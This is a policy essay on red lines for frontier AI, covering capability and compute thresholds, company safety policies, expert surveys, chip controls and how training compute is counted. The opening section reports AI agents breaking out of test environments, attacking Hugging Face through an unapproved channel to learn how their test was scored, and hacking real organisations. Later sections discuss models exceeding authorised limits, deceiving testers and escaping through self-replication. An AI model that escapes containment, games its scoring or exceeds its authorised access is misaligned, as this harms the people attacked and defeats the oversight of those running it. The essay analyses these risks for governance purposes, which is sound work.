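The incidents of summer 2026 also showed that testing a dangerous model can itself be dangerous. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the July breakout from OpenAI's test environment. It reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that the whole group had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel nobody had approved. METR judged that the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical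 report, the company found only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, that its own agents were probably responsible.

At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured. According to the Anadolu Agency, the earliest of these tests took place in April.

Both cases support drawing the line earlier, because a developer has to build a dangerous model before anyone can test it, and may not notice when the test goes wrong. But they are weak evidence that tests miss dangerous abilities, since the companies were testing for hacking skills and the models had them. Better isolation might have prevented the breaches, and none of the damage appears to have been permanent.

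### From a trained model to permanent harm

A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model would not cover what the company does with the model before release. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers what companies would do with models that could substantially speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for their own use and only a fifth expected public release. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of all 25 participants expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for themselves.) The most common reasons for keeping the models internal were that a company would not want to help its competitors (12 interviews) and that it would rather spend scarce computing power on its own research (10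 interviews).

Theft is a danger too, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. But a law could apply a capability threshold to internal use, before release, and could require protection against theft before training starts. Theft and secret use are good reasons to act before release, but they are a reason to forbid training only if one doubts that these protections would work.

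The argument depends mainly on the possibility that the harm would be permanent. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive risks such as mass unemployment, AI-assisted biological attacks and police states, though these could be catastrophic on an unprecedented scale. They treat AI that could permanently take power away from humans differently, because people would have no chance to learn from the failure. They accept that a ban is not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but they make an exception for superintelligence.

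The evidence here is mostly expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. This measures how worried the researchers are. No experiment could safely confirm the premise, but the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't strong evidence against it.

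### The case for capability thresholds

A capability threshold is closer than a compute threshold to what people fear. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) describes a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as even further removed. Suppose two developers use the same amount of compute, one to train a model that predicts the weather and the other to train one that writes attack software. A compute cap would stop both or neither, while a capability threshold could stop only the second. It could also catch a small model trained on dangerous biological data with compute well below any cap.

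Basing the line on tests of what a model can do gives developers a chance to fix the problem. If a model can help people make a pathogen but its developer can reliably block those requests, everyone else can keep using it for chemistry homework or drug research. The threshold also does not need resetting each time someone finds a way to train with less compute. And an authority that stops a model because of a test can show the results to a court or a foreign government, whereas under a compute cap it can show only that the training run was large.

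For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues say that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler propose that regulators use compute to identify the models that deserve attention, then use evaluations to help decide which safeguards are appropriate. This is probably the most common view among specialists, though there is no consensus. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some researchers favour well-designed compute thresholds, some want to avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and others would accept them only in combination with measures more closely tied to risk.

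It is also unclear whether any amount of compute is a natural place for a line. Participants at a November 2024 meeting of the OECD's expert group on the future of AI suggested that a threshold suits cases in which the risk rises substantially above some value, as with speed limits (OECD, 2025). Nobody has found such a value for training compute. Scher and colleagues want a low cap for that reason, but the same ignorance makes it hard to justify any particular number to those whose work it would stop.

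Capability thresholds have a similar problem, since somebody must decide how much capability is too much. Aviation regulators can set limits using probabilities. In the US, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post with the same title as Koessler's paper, describes a discussion of such standards at the AI Action Summit. Participants thought it difficult to set them for AI because the systems are new, keep changing and have many uses. Others pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

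The case for capability thresholds is strong when tests work and mistakes can be corrected, but it is weakest for a system that can deceive its testers and cause permanent harm. Supporters of a cap worry most about that kind of system.

### How company thresholds have fared

AI companies have been trying out capability thresholds on their own models. Twelve companies published or updated safety policies in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. That year, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that they would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added safeguards to these models but still released them.

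OpenAI's handling of Astra is the most important case so far. In August 2026, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened controls. On 1 September, it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to its full hacking abilities. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

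The threshold clearly led OpenAI to publicly give Astra the company's most alarming label and withhold a valuable part of the product. But OpenAI had already built the model and used it internally, and most customers waited only days for the rest. Under a red line that applied regardless of safeguards, OpenAI could not have released Astra at all. A few weeks of use cannot settle whether its safeguards are good enough.

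Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. So test results can stop a release, at least when a company chooses to act on them.

Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its pause pledge in a new policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues had cited its earlier policy, along with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as containing commitments along the lines of pausing when a model crossed a threshold and the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor described the change as a way to avoid slowing development.

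This is good evidence that a company will struggle to keep an expensive promise while its rivals are free to continue, but much weaker evidence against capability thresholds in general. Anthropic could have dropped a voluntary compute cap just as easily, and a government could write a capability threshold into law. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2024 seem to have expected this kind of trouble. Of all the survey's statements, they disagreed most strongly with the one that AI companies alone should set thresholds.

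### The danger of drawing the line too early

In 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, and at first withheld the full version because it feared misuse. Someone who wanted a precursor limit could easily have argued for stopping there, which would have ruled out GPT-3. Even the French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the Global Call for AI Red Lines, thinks that banning GPT-3 would probably have been a mistake. Its researchers also worry that a ban that proved unnecessary would make the next warning less credible.

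But the example is hard to learn from, because people found out that GPT-3 was harmless enough only after OpenAI built it. Miotti's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP raises the same problem with a more recent model. It would have allowed GPT-3 but not GPT-4, which outside researchers estimate took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and which did not cause a catastrophe either.

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. One expert at the OECD group's meeting worried that bans could restrict useful applications, and suggested more work on how to avoid this.

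It helps to write the trade-off down. Let p be the probability that training above a proposed limit leads to a permanent catastrophe that the limit would have prevented and a capability threshold would not. Let L be the size of that loss and C the cost of obeying the limit, including the benefits people give up. The limit is worth having if

p × L > C

Supporters tend to focus on L. If the loss is human extinction, even a small p may be enough to justify the limit, and Scher and colleagues note that societies already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely than the 10% chance of extinction that many experts estimate. But someone who accepts that estimate and expects tests and safeguards to stop nine out of ten such catastrophes should set p at 1% at most, and lower if a developer could cause the same catastrophe while staying below the limit. Even 1% would justify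 a very large C. Someone who thinks p is closer to one in a million could reasonably conclude that C is too high.

Drawing the line too early is also easier to correct than drawing it too late. Governments can raise a cap that turns out to be too low, although those who benefit from it may resist and the lost time can't be recovered. They could not undo a human extinction that resulted from acting too late. This is a good reason to err on the early side, but it isn't enough to determine how early, because it applies equally to a cap at the level of GPT-2.

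### What experts and AI researchers think

The largest survey on these questions is the one by Schuett and colleagues, which they published in August 2025. They invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question. These are the average scores most relevant here:

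| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Some thresholds should combine capabilities and safeguards | 1.13 |
| Some thresholds should be red lines, whatever the safeguards | 1.01 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Compute thresholds should identify models that need closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Compute thresholds alone should not decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
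| Companies should pause development if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Someone should check before training whether a system exceeds any threshold | 0.46 |
| Someone should check before deployment | 1.46 |

The experts liked red lines on capabilities much more than thresholds based on compute, and they disagreed about using compute more than about anything else in the survey. Participants from companies tended to oppose even using compute to select models for scrutiny (an average of −0.17), while the others tended to support it (0.79). Many had no firm view on the details. On whether there should be at least two tiers of compute threshold, 13.7% answered "I don't know", the highest share for any statement, and 24.2% neither agreed nor disagreed. On a single compute threshold, 12.4% answered "I don't know".

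These results count against a ban based on compute alone, but less decisively than they seem to. None of the 98 statements proposed a compute cap, and the statement that compute alone should not decide began by calling compute an imperfect proxy for risk, which may have encouraged the experts to agree. The low score for checks before training matters more, because the argument from timing depends on acting before training. Still, the experts gave these answers almost two years before the breakouts of 2026.

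Forty-five people took part in a public consultation that ran alongside the survey. Nineteen said an advantage of compute is that it lets people assess a system before it is developed and deployed. But 25 called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted to use it only with other kinds of threshold.

Field and colleagues interviewed researchers about a narrower red line, on AI systems that do AI research. They invited 182 researchers and spoke to 25 in August and September 2025: seven from leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine from universities, three from elsewhere in industry and two from non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mostly because it would speed up all the others.

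They still disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, even though the interviewers defined the term loosely, as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments. One former company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another warned that a line drawn too early could hold back beneficial work and that one drawn too late would be useless. A researcher still at a company suspected that any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it without much happening.

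Almost all of them favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. They mostly agreed on the danger but disagreed on whether to set a red line before it. The sample was small and not random, and the team used an AI model to help sort participants' positions into categories, so the split suggests real disagreement but does not reliably measure its extent.

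## Which precursors of dangerous AI could be limited?

Highly enriched uranium suits arms control for four reasons, which also make reasonable tests for anything that goes into an AI system:

- **The danger depends on it.** Nobody can build a uranium bomb without it.
- **Inspectors can measure it beforehand.** They can weigh the material and check its enrichment before a bomb exists.
- **It is hard to replace.** The main alternative is plutonium, which inspectors also watch.
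- **Few harmless activities need it.** Most power stations can do without it.

No precursor of dangerous AI does as well on all four criteria. Chips are easy to count but have many harmless uses, while a capability such as self-replication is closer to the danger but hard to detect until somebody has built the model. Most of the detailed proposals come from a few researchers at MIRI. Their technical arguments mostly hold up whether or not one shares MIRI's aim of halting work on superintelligence, but how low they set the limits depends on that aim.

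### Chips and the machines that make them

Dangerous AI depends on chips as long as training an advanced model takes thousands of them. New chips are also easy to count at the factory. In 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors used in them. Probably only two or three of TSMC's plants could run the process used to make most AI chips. Two or three companies dominated the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to the processor.

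This supply chain also includes ASML's lithography machines, and a country shut out of it would struggle to replace it. China is building its own, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

MIRI's draft agreement would let factories continue to make AI chips as long as inspectors could track each one to a declared data center. Member countries could normally sell one another chips, but selling chip-making equipment would require the consent of the whole executive council, initially the United States and China. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a country that joined the agreement, built factories and then withdrew could keep producing chips for much longer.

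Chips fail the test on harmless uses, because the chips that train new models also run existing ones. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case tracking fails. Such a ban would gradually take away services people already use as old chips wore out. It also would not cover chips already sold, which Barnett considers much harder to track than new ones, partly because there are no formal records of smuggled chips.

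### Concentrations of chips

MIRI's draft limits the chips an owner may keep together outside monitored sites to the combined computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, since a single chip is little use for training an advanced model. Anyone with more would have 120 days to register them and move them to a declared facility. Chips count together if they share a location, work on the same task over a network, or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, which internet connections outside data centers usually don't reach. Three servers in one building, each with eight H100s, would exceed the limit.

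The draft does not cap the size of a declared site. A company could keep a data center with 100,000 chips and use it for permitted work, such as running existing models. A university with 24 chips might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think this would not be too burdensome, since many organisations already rent computing power remotely.

The proposal sets its inspection threshold at 16 H100 chips partly to fit its limits on training, which forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second if they work at half their top speed and use a low-precision form of arithmetic that roughly doubles that speed. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but 10^24 only after two years. A cluster small enough to escape inspection would therefore be too slow to exceed the 10^24 cap in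 a practical amount of time.

Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not exceed the limit by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. The exact number is still a guess. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave eight chips as a clearly safe number, and the limit might have to come down to that, according to the draft.

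The main way around such a limit is to link several small clusters. Ten hidden clusters of 16 chips each, costing $5 million in total, could reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if they could train one model over ordinary internet connections without losing speed. AI companies and smaller groups already publish research on training across distant sites. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the limit on their size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A skilled group might be able to disguise that traffic.

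### Single training runs

A limit on concentrations of chips mainly helps to enforce a limit on training. Barnett argues for acting at this step because training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, while the finished model can run on just a few. An authority has to watch only a modest number of very large sites to prevent the training, but it would have to watch almost every small site to stop people using the model afterwards. Deleting the model is not a reliable remedy, because one of the best openly released models takes up only about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

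The compute used in a training run is also easy to measure, since a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data. But developers can partly replace it with better algorithms or by further training an existing model. MIRI's draft separately caps that further training at 10^23 FLOP.

Barnett says governments might have to monitor how people run models, as well as how they train them, if a permitted model could become dangerous just by computing for longer before it answers. This monitoring would be easier if the extra computation required a large cluster, because inspectors would already be watching large clusters.

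By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. A cap at that level would directly stop only a small number of developers.

### Research on training methods

A compute cap limits AI capabilities only if nobody learns to do more with the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. The largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored would shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three. Inspectors would then have to track single chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it worked. Their factor of three is at the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, which go up to 60.

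Another worry is that efficiency could jump suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If progress were steady, governments would have time to lower the cap, but a jump might come without warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

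For these reasons, the draft agreement would restrict research into:

- training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs;
- ways to spread training over many sites, or to evade the compute limits;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

An international office would decide which of this research to allow under monitoring and which to ban. Governments would have to prevent people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

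The broader version of the draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of the most advanced models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The narrower version allows more harmless work, but officials would have to judge what counts as "significantly" or "dramatically", often before the researchers know what they will find.

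Much of this research would also be easy to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett of the innovations behind two advanced models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers came up with about half of these innovations using less computing capacity than eight H100s, half of what the draft would let anyone own without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would often need a bigger, more visible cluster to find out which ideas work at scale.

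Researchers may be easier to find than their experiments. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models. If governments made this work a crime, he expects the effort going into it would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative.

### Earlier attempts to restrict research

The United States has restricted nuclear research since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the act, information about making nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union, which had spies in the American bomb project, from testing its own bomb in 1949. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar information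 appeared elsewhere.

Still, few countries have built nuclear weapons, and secrecy is probably part of the reason. Officials could recognise the most dangerous information, such as bomb designs, and anyone who obtained it still needed enriched uranium or plutonium.

Controls on encryption failed. In 1954 the US government classed cryptography as a munition, which made exporting it without permission a crime. The controls were workable while governments did most of the research. But in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and other researchers soon built practical systems that used it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program, which spread abroad over the internet. Campaigners printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts.

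By then banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies were losing business because they had to sell weaker versions abroad. In 1996 the government moved most commercial encryption to lighter rules, and a federal court ruled that source code was protected speech. The government lifted most of the remaining controls in 2000.

Biologists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. In 1974 a group of them called for a pause on some genetic-engineering experiments, and at the Asilomar conference the following year scientists agreed on safety rules that prohibited the most dangerous experiments. But the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme for about two decades after signing it.

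AI research today is more like encryption research than bomb design. Much of it is public, companies around the world profit from it, and a useful idea may fit in a short paper. The main difference is that encryption runs on any computer, while an AI developer still needs many chips to turn a better method into a more capable model. Limits on research might therefore slow AI progress if governments also controlled the chips, but such limits would probably not stop ideas from spreading.

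### AI that does AI research

Limits on human researchers would matter much less if AI could do their work. Scher notes that a secret project now needs both experts and chips, but will need only chips once AI can do the research. A model capable of this research could run on a small cluster and look for ways to train its successor with less compute, which would also weaken the compute cap. Barnett therefore counts such a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it could do no direct harm.

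Companies define this capability differently. Google DeepMind's safety policy describes the risk as the misuse of "models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", which might lead to the unsafe development or spread of other powerful models. A good programming assistant could fit that description. Anthropic's example, an entry-level remote researcher, is more demanding.

OpenAI treats automated AI research partly as a goal. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

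Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, tried to be more exact. They started from the IDAIS red line against AI that improves itself without human approval and help, which had left unclear what meaningful approval would involve. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they proposed two thresholds:

- **AI agents automate most internal research and engineering.** A company reaches this point when it would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.
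- **AI agents can dramatically accelerate improvement in catastrophic capabilities.** Within about a year, they could produce AI capable of disrupting key government institutions or killing tens of millions of people. They could do so with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training, and with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills.

A company could roughly estimate whether it had automated most of its research, but it is unlikely to test this directly by laying off half its staff. Nobody could directly test for the more dangerous threshold without starting the process it describes. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never reach that threshold.

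They don't propose to forbid either. They call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and recommend safeguards that developers should have in place by then. These include detecting agents that start unauthorised training runs, telling governments about new catastrophic risks, and protecting models from theft.

Another difficulty is that this kind of automation has already begun. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in London at a conference called the Athens Roundtable. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants noted that developers already use AI to train and improve other AI. Because self-improvement is continuous, any limit on it would look arbitrary and cause political and technical disputes.

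The participants also discussed a narrower ban, which would stop models from updating their own weights while in use. This ban would be easier to define, but it would not cover agents that write the code and run the experiments for the next model.

Figures from Anthropic suggest how fast a company can pass any point on the scale. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic would have passed a limit of 5%, 10% or 20% within those six months. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, people still supervised the work, and the share of work Claude led doesn't measure its share of the progress. A company facing a legal limit would also have an incentive to classify more of the work as led by humans.

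Scher suggests a more measurable approach, in which an agreement might require that computer code make up no more than 5% of a model's training data and that the finished model score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors could check the data before training. However, a model that had seen so little code would probably be bad at helping with programming, which is one of the main things people want from AI. A low test score is also weak protection because, as Scher acknowledges, nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

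### Self-replication

A model that can replicate itself could copy its files to new servers, obtain the computing power to run there, and adapt when people try to shut it down. Clymer and colleagues worry that such a model could escape while it was still fairly weak and become extremely dangerous after months or years of improving itself. A RAND report considered extreme ways to stop an escaped AI, such as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or a shutdown of the global internet. Barnett, who cites the report, thinks even these might not work. These arguments are about what future models might do, and they provide little evidence of how soon a model could do it.

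Self-replication is not a very reliable sign of danger. Barnett points out that some models might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. A model that could cause a catastrophe would not need to self-replicate to spread, since a thief or a careless employee could copy it.

Self-replication is in one respect a better candidate for a red line than automated research, because hardly anyone has a good reason to want a model that copies itself without permission. A government could forbid such copying with little harm to anyone. But the underlying skills are ordinary ones, such as renting servers, moving files and restarting programs after a failure, so a ban on every model capable of self-replication might also rule out useful assistants for people who manage computer networks.

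### The precursors compared

In the table below, "yes" counts in favour of a limit.

| Precursor | Does the danger depend on it? | Can inspectors measure it beforehand? | Is it hard to replace? | Do few harmless activities need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Yes, with today's methods | Yes, there are few factories and suppliers | Yes | No, it also makes chips for phones |
| AI chips | Yes, with today's methods | Yes for new chips, less so for those already sold | Mostly | No, they also run existing models |
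| Large concentrations of chips | Yes, with today's methods | Yes for big sites, with difficulty for small ones | Partly, since small clusters might work together | No, but owners could keep them at monitored sites |
| Large training runs | Mostly | Yes | Less so as methods improve | No, though few developers carry them out |
| Research on training methods | Partly, since more compute also improves AI | Poorly | Yes while skilled people are scarce, but not once AI can do the work | No |
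| Automated AI research | Partly, since humans could also make the discoveries | Poorly, and mostly by testing a finished model | No | No, it overlaps with ordinary programming |
| Self-replication | No | Poorly, and only by testing a finished model | No, people can copy models too | Yes for unauthorised copying, no for the skills involved |

These tests do not account for the harm a delay would do. Barnett thinks governments would struggle to regain control of chips that had spread widely, but would find it almost impossible to undo a published training method or the creation of a dangerous model. Delay is therefore most harmful for research and automated AI, which are also the hardest to define. Governments could limit chips and large training runs first while they worked out definitions for the rest, but this would help only if the definitions were ready before AI could do the research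 itself.

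## How is training compute counted?

A limit on training compute works only if a developer and an inspector arrive at roughly the same number for the same run. The two standard methods estimate compute either from the model and its training data or from the chips used. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains both methods for companies covered by the EU's AI Act. The guidelines do not bind those companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

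### From the model or from the chips

The first method multiplies the size of the model by the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes in training, counting repeats. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how to change each parameter, which takes about four more.

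This formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if we count only those 37 billion parameters. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

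The second method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, or the average share of that peak the chips achieve. An inspector can count chips and hours without seeing the model, but usually needs the developer's help to find the utilisation.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024, to try both methods. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

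6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time and a utilisation of 38–43%. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s at the precision Meta used, so at 40% utilisation the second method gives:

(3.084 × 10^7 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result is 16% higher. One likely reason is that the chips were not training the whole time. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period.

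The methods can disagree much more when nobody has measured the utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 H100 hours to train. The Commission assumes that the chips ran at 50% of their peak, and so estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The description matches Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. If that is the model, the first method gives only 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth as much.

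The two results are on opposite sides of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. Training Llama 3.2 1B itself would have used about 5% of the chips' capacity. Meta trained it partly on the outputs of larger models, so the chips may have spent much of their time running those models.

### Precision and utilisation

A chip's peak speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

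The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach its cap of 10^24 FLOP. This matches 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed, or 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the run would take five years.

The difference matters for inspections too. The last column below uses the example of a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips from the discussion of breakout time:

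| Assumption | Useful FLOP/s per H100 | 16 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in | 10,000 chips reach 10^26 FLOP in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 9.9 × 10^14 | 2 years | 117 days |
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 4.0 × 10^14 | 5 years | 290 days |
| 8-bit, 17% utilisation | 3.4 × 10^14 | 5.8 years | 340 days |

The last row shows what DeepSeek achieved with V3. It did most of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision and reported 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, on a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed. Halving the precision doubled the chip's peak speed, but DeepSeek got no more useful work out of each chip than Meta had at 16 bits. MIRI therefore assumed training that was fast for its time. A safety limit should err in that direction, because inspectors who planned for 290 days could arrive months too late if a more skilled team needed only 117.

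A rule also has to define a chip's peak speed. Nvidia advertises some speeds that are twice as high as those above, but they apply only when the chip can skip certain numbers because they are zero. Newer chips can also work with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s if both use 8-bit arithmetic, but about 4.5 if each uses its fastest format. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents could therefore allow either seven B200s or three, depending on the definition.

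The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. US export controls instead give more weight to operations with more bits, rating chips by multiplying speed by bit length. Under a training cap weighted this way, a developer could do twice as many operations by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. The model would be little worse for it, since DeepSeek reported that its 8-bit training raised the model's error by less than 0.25%. Equal counting is therefore the better choice for a cap on training runs. For a limit on the size of clusters, it is safer to measure a cluster's speed at the fastest precision that works for training.

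Utilisation also needs a definition. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Doing this for the whole model raises the number of operations the chips perform from about six per parameter for each token to about eight. The Commission excludes the repeated work from the total, so the utilisation figure has to exclude it too. Common monitoring software reports utilisation as the share of time a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% while the chip does 40% of the arithmetic it could.

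Because of these difficulties, the Commission accepts any method the developer judges accurate to within 30% of its reported estimate. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could then have used anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the upper figure is just over the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

A 30% error in the compute estimate is tolerable for a trigger threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argue that the exact counting method is not critical, since the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 30% error equals about ten weeks of growth. Under a compute cap, though, the same error could determine whether a run is legal. An authority could require the estimate plus a 30% margin to stay under the cap, so a cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow estimates up to 7.7 × 10^24.

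### What belongs in the total

Developers usually train a model in stages. The first stage, pre-training, uses a huge and varied collection of data and has traditionally been by far the largest. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model using a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and an algorithm changes its parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

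Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training compute. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Research linking compute to performance was also based on pre-training. And many companies fine-tune the same model, so measuring the compute used for every version would be a burden.

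The second reason still holds to some extent, but the first is now weaker. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Counting only pre-training would leave out about half of such a model's training compute.

The Commission counts training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, it includes only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters. To decide whether the model poses "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties, it uses a cumulative total that should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

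This total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters would use 8 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens. The Commission counts all of this compute even if the developer keeps only the best tenth of the tokens, because selecting them required generating the rest. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning should presumably count in the same way. The compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data does not count, since developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text.

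California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is much less detailed. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a "frontier model" is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" by the developer. The definition leaves most other questions open:

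| Type of computation | European Commission (cumulative total) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one | Does not count | Not mentioned |
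| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Do not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Do not count | Not mentioned |
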